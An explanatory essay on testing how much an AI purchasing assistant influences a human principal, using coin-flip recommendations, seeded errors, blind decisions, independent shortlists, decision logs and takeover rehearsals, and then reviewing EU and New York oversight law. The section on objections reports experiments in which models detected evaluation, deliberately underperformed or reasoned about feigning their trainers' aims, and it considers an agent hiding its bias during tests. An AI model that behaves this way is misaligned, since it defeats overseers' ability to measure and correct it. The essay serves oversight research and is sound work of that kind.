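The first half of the working test is whether a delegate with different leanings would have changed the course. The pump maker could find out by assigning the assistant's leanings at random. It would first define a close order, perhaps as one where both foundries can meet the deadline and their quotes are within 2% of each other. For each close order, the assistant would recommend a foundry chosen by coin flip. The head of purchasing would decide as usual, and someone else would record how often her choice matched the coin. If the assistant had no influence, they would match about half the time. In the analysts' trial, the match rate was 86%.

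If ordinary records show that the first foundry gets 55% of the close orders, it may simply be slightly better. But a coin flip has nothing to do with which foundry is better, so if the choices match the coin flip reliably more than 50% of the time, the recommendation must be influencing them.

A test on single orders measures only the lean's influence over those orders. To learn whether the lean determines the firm's course, a larger company could assign one lean to each division for a year. The test would give one result per division, however many orders each placed. Suppose there are 20 divisions, and assistants favour the first foundry in ten and the second foundry in the other ten. If nine of the first group and three of the second come to depend on the first foundry, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 2% of the time. If the figures were eight and four, it would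 do so about 17% of the time, and the company couldn't conclude much.

An assistant told to favour one foundry may argue harder than he normally would. The test therefore shows how far he can lead the principal, but not which way he usually leads her.

The firm can measure an AI agent's usual lean separately by giving it the same decision many times with no memory of earlier attempts. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) uses this method to correct statistical results. In one example, an agent tried six measures of attitudes to welfare and chose the one with "the clearest negative estimate". Choosing the best of six makes a chance result look stronger than it is. The researchers reran the agent on resampled versions of the data to estimate the effect of its choices, and the correction raised the p-value from 0.012 to 0.030.

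The pump maker could have the agent rerun last year's purchasing decisions where the foundries' quotes were close, with the foundries' names swapped. If the agent's choice follows the name instead of the quote, it has a preference that price doesn't explain. The test is cheap and safe because it doesn't affect real orders. But the head of purchasing isn't involved, so the test can't show whether she would have accepted the agent's choices.

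### How many decisions a test needs

Suppose the principal's choice matches the coin with probability p. A standard formula gives the number of decisions needed to distinguish p from one half:

n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. If p is 0.55, the top of the fraction is about 1.40 and the bottom is 0.05. Dividing them gives about 28, and squaring that gives about 780 decisions.

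The last column of this table returns to the earlier example, in which the second foundry closes its production line for the firm if it gets less than 48% of 10,000 evenly balanced orders:

| Share of decisions that follow the lean | Decisions needed | Chance that a test of 300 decisions detects it | Chance that the second foundry closes its line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | about 19,600 | 6% | 2% |
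| 53% | about 2,200 | 17% | 98% |
| 55% | about 780 | 40% | over 99.9% |
| 60% | about 190 | 93% | over 99.9% |
| 86% | about 15 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The 53% row is worrying because a firm that tested 300 orders would probably miss the lean, even though it is almost certain to lose a supplier as a result of it. If 159 of the 300 orders followed the coin, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 59%. That range includes both no influence and far more influence than it would take to close the line. A firm should therefore work out the smallest lean that would matter to it before choosing how many orders to test.

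Strong influence is much easier to detect. The 15 decisions in the last row are enough only if each is independent of the others, but one person's decisions tend to resemble each other, so a few dozen would be safer. Without a coin, the firm would need far more orders. Comparing a delegate who picks the first foundry 55% of the time with a neutral one who handles similar orders would take about 1,560 orders from each.

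### Planting errors among real proposals

Airports test their baggage screeners by adding fake images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. The machine then displays a notice that the image was a test, and managers learn how many of the fake weapons each screener finds. A firm can do the same by planting errors, such as an order for the wrong alloy or a quote with a misplaced decimal point. If a planted order gets through, the purchasing software must stop it before it reaches a foundry.

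Planting errors in what the principal is asked to approve measures how closely she looks at it. The test takes little effort, but it needs a fair number of planted errors. If she catches all 30, she could still be missing up to about 10% of errors in general.

Seeding can also make reviewers look better than they are. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search pictures of cluttered objects for a target. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in a hundred did. A firm that plants an error in every tenth proposal therefore learns how its staff perform when errors are common, but they may miss more when errors are rare.

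A bad score is more informative than a good one. Someone who approves the wrong alloy can't be studying the orders closely enough to notice a slight preference between foundries. But someone who catches every wrong alloy may still miss the preference, because it isn't an error. Herdagdelen and colleagues make the related point that most research on over-reliance assumes each decision has a right answer.

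To test for drift more closely, the firm could give the reviewer a made-up month of orders in which every one is defensible but nearly all the close calls go to the same foundry, then see whether she mentions the pattern. If she approves the whole month without comment, the firm has learned that reviewing orders one at a time won't protect it from depending on one supplier.

### Deciding before the delegate speaks

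People are bad at judging how much others influence them, so asking the principal about her delegate's influence would be a simpler test but an unreliable one. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students listings with altered prices. The agents had seven to nine years' experience on average. The listed price affected both groups' valuations equally, but most of the agents denied being influenced, while the students admitted it.

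The principal can instead decide some cases before she hears from the delegate. For a random sample of orders, the firm hides the assistant's recommendation until the head of purchasing has written down her choice and her reasons. She then sees the recommendation and makes a final decision. For another random sample, she sees the recommendation first, as usual.

Suppose she agrees with her assistant on 60% of the orders she decides unaided and 90% of those where he gives his recommendation first. The 30-point difference measures his influence, and about 30 orders of each kind would usually be enough to detect it. If she agrees with him 90% of the time in both cases, he is proposing what she would have chosen anyway, and her low override rate is a good sign. Weingast and Moran could not draw this distinction from the number of hearings.

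There is good reason to expect a gap. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research showing that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. KIberblick compares this to a meeting in which the first person to name a figure sets the range for everyone else.

The main drawback is the time the principal spends doing work she had delegated. At 20 minutes each, 30 unaided decisions take ten hours. *Everything but the Software* (2026) proposes a lighter version for everyday use, in which people record the alternatives and their reasons before accepting an agent's recommendation, but does not test it.

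High agreement can be misleading if the delegate has already shaped the principal's judgement or her options. After three years of orders, the head of purchasing might choose the first foundry unaided every time because only that foundry can still deliver. So the test works best before the firm is locked in. Her own choices may also vary from week to week. Having her decide a few orders twice would show how much of the disagreement with her assistant comes from that variation.

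### Asking someone else for a list

None of these tests reveals options that never reached the principal. To find them, a second party can draw up its own list from the original request, without seeing the delegate's. The principal then chooses from the combined list without knowing who proposed what. If, in 3 of 20 such decisions, she picks an option her delegate left out, he has probably been settling some decisions for her by leaving options off his shortlist. With only 20 decisions, though, the true rate could be from 3% to 38%.

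Comparing the lists also gives a rough estimate of how many options both parties missed. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake, marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. Suppose the assistant finds six suitable foundries and a consultant finds five, with three on both lists. The consultant found half of the assistant's six, so she probably found about half of all suitable foundries. Since she found five, the total would be about ten. The lists contain eight different foundries, so about two are missing from both.

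The estimate assumes the two searches are independent. If both people use the same trade directory, their lists will overlap heavily and the estimate will be too low. AI agents can share blind spots in the same way, as the similarities between Claude Code and Codex in the immigration study suggest.

AI systems make second opinions much easier to get. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026), AI analysts worked independently on the same question. Their analyses varied in ways similar to those of human teams and took a small fraction of the effort. Two agents may also fail in different places. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* found almost no correlation (−0.06) between the changes in Claude Code's and Codex's choices when both were given the same slanted instruction. For a decision that matters, a sensible precaution would be to ask both an AI agent from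 another supplier and a person with different sources.

### Recording whose idea it was

According to usage records, Claude Code users make 70% of planning decisions, but that figure is a single average, so it can't show a change over time. To detect drift, a principal needs to measure this share every month for the same people and the same kind of work. The record of each planning decision should include who first suggested the chosen option, what the alternatives were and who approved it.

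A record of decisions can give very different results depending on whether it counts suggestions or approvals. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) traced decisions in three experiments that people and AI agents carried out together. The human participant made between 163 and 216 decisions in each experiment. A count of approvals would credit all of these to the person, but between 41% and 56% of them used an idea from the team's lead agent. Using a colleague's good idea is not a loss of control, so one such percentage proves little. If it rose from 40% to 80% over a year while the work stayed the same, the principal would have reason to try one of the more direct tests.

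A record of who suggested what has to come from the work itself, because written reports leave out many decisions. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) compared 19 human and 204 AI analyses with the code behind them. The AI agents' reports revealed about 64% of the decisions found in the code, and the human analysts' reports about 53%. Wilmers and colleagues report that Anthropic's employees already build tools to make their agents' work visible, and such tools could also keep this record.

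The results also depend on who classifies the decisions. The X-ray researchers compared human raters with AI models but had no correct answers against which to check either. If a firm replaces the model that reads its transcripts, the user's measured share may change even if nobody is working differently. Small changes also take large samples to detect. To identify a fall from 70% to 65%, a firm would need about 1,400 decisions from each period, and more if decisions from the same session resemble each other.

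### Taking a decision back for a while

A principal who could resume making a decision tomorrow has lost less control than one who would need a year. *Measuring and Improving Human Agency in a World of AI Agents*, a talk by a member of Anthropic's societal impacts team, proposes measuring how easily people can take back control, how quickly their skills fade, and how far institutions become tied to particular tools.

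A rehearsal would answer these questions. For one month a year, the head of purchasing could place every order herself and send a fifth of the work to the second foundry. She would record how long it took before castings arrived on time, what they cost, and what she no longer knew how to do. Suppose the second foundry needs two weeks to start and charges 1% more in the first year, then needs two months and charges 6% more in the second. The firm is becoming locked in, and it has found out while the second foundry will still take its orders.

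Testing a kill switch shows only that a program will stop. The firm also needs to rehearse to find out whether anyone can do the work afterwards. Mitchell and colleagues cite an irony of automation that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more an automated system does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when they have to take over. The software developers' lower comprehension scores after delegating work to AI are consistent with this.

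The rehearsal is the most disruptive of the six tests, and it can be too reassuring, because staff who know the date can prepare for it and a foundry that can handle 20 orders may not be able to handle 2,000. But the orders it sends to the second foundry also help keep that foundry available.

### Objections to testing

The coin-flip test and seeded errors both involve some deception. According to KIberblick, none of the analysts in Anthropic's trial suspected that their agent's view had been assigned. An employer that did this secretly could lose its staff's trust. Airports tell screeners that false images will appear but not when. A firm could likewise announce that it sometimes assigns recommendations at random, explain the results afterwards, and promise not to use them against individuals. The announcement may make people more careful, in which case the test will understate how much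 they normally defer. If so, the firm could keep reminding them about the test so that they stay careful.

Random recommendations could also do harm in real work. The possible loss is small for the pump maker's close orders. If 780 orders cost $2,000 each and one quote is always 2% higher, following the coin every time would cost about $15,600, or 1% of the spending. The coin also picks each foundry about equally often, so 780 flips would typically leave one only about 28 orders ahead. Assigning a lean to a whole division is riskier, because a year of fewer orders may be enough to lose a supplier. When people's safety or income depends on the choice, the test should use past cases or simulations.

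Reviewers may also learn to recognise the tests. Suppose one proposal in 20 contains a seeded error and one in 1,000 contains a real one. A reviewer will encounter 50 seeded errors for every real one, so she may come to assume that any error she sees is a test and that missing it does no harm. Seeding fewer errors would help, as would basing them on real past mistakes, like the old failures that the operator in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* had recreated.

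The most difficult objection is that delegates, both people and AI systems, can behave differently when someone is testing them. *Intelligent AI Delegation* cites experiments in which advanced models detected that they were under evaluation, deliberately underperformed, or reasoned about pretending to share their trainers' aims. These were controlled experiments, so they don't show how often this happens in ordinary work. But if an agent hides its bias when old orders are replayed, that test is worthless.

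The best protection is to test during real work, where the agent can't tell a test from an ordinary order. The firm can swap the foundries' names in a live request before the agent sees it, then swap them back before anyone places the order. It can also compare the agent's choices in replays with its choices in similar live orders. If the agent picks the first foundry half the time in replays and 60% of the time in live orders, the firm should find out why, although the live orders may differ in a way that explains the gap. An agent that can never tell whether it is being tested would have to hide its lean all the time, and a lean that never affects a decision can't cause drift. Occasional testing may therefore discipline a delegate much as the threat of hearings disciplined the FTC.

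### What the law asks for

The European Union's AI Act contains the best-known legal duty of human oversight. Article 14 requires suppliers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, credit, public benefits and policing. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise the duty, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the system's output, and override or reverse it. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

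Neither duty applies yet. Both were due to take effect in August 2026, at least for the uses just listed, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July:

| Kind of high-risk system | New starting date |
|---|---|
| Systems for listed uses, such as hiring or public benefits | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems that are products, or safety components of products, under EU safety law | 2 August 2028 |

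The European Union cited the late arrival of technical standards as one reason for the delay. The new regulation also lets the European Commission limit some duties, including Article 14, for products whose own safety laws already give equal protection. If a type of system is lawfully on the market before its starting date for the new duties, suppliers can generally keep selling it without meeting them, as long as they don't change its design. The regulation also weakened the duty to train staff, so organisations must now support their staff's understanding of AI but don't have to guarantee any particular level of it.

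Article 14 is about what an overseer is able to do. A firm could comply by giving a trained employee a clear screen and a working override button, even if she then approved everything. The Act requires suppliers to test high-risk systems for performance and risks, but not to measure how far users follow the systems' recommendations. Mitchell and colleagues also complain that such rules barely address whether overseers can realistically do what is expected of them.

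The Act does refer to influence when it defines high-risk systems. A system for one of the listed uses can be exempt from the category if it poses no significant risk, including by not "materially influencing" the outcome of a decision. The supplier makes this assessment itself and must document it, but the Act doesn't require an experiment. A coin-flip test would provide much better evidence than a written argument.

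European data protection law comes closer to examining real authority. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. This test depends on the score's influence on the outcome rather than on the bank's formal authority. But the court did not say how strong that influence must be or how to measure it.

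New York City's law on automated hiring tools also depends on how much a tool influences decisions. It applies when a tool's output replaces or substantially assists an employer's judgement, for example by counting for more than any other factor. The employer must then have an independent auditor compare the tool's results for different groups of applicants. The auditor doesn't have to find out how many applicants would have got the job without the tool.

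None of these laws requires an organisation to test how much a delegate influences its decisions. Most purchasing and coding agents fall outside them, since the AI Act doesn't list choosing a foundry or a database as a high-risk use. Where the laws apply, a regulator will probably see records showing that a qualified person approved each decision. *Everything but the Software* observes that an approval record alone can't establish that the person evaluated the alternatives independently. To check, the regulator could ask for a sample of cases that the same person decided before seeing the recommendation.
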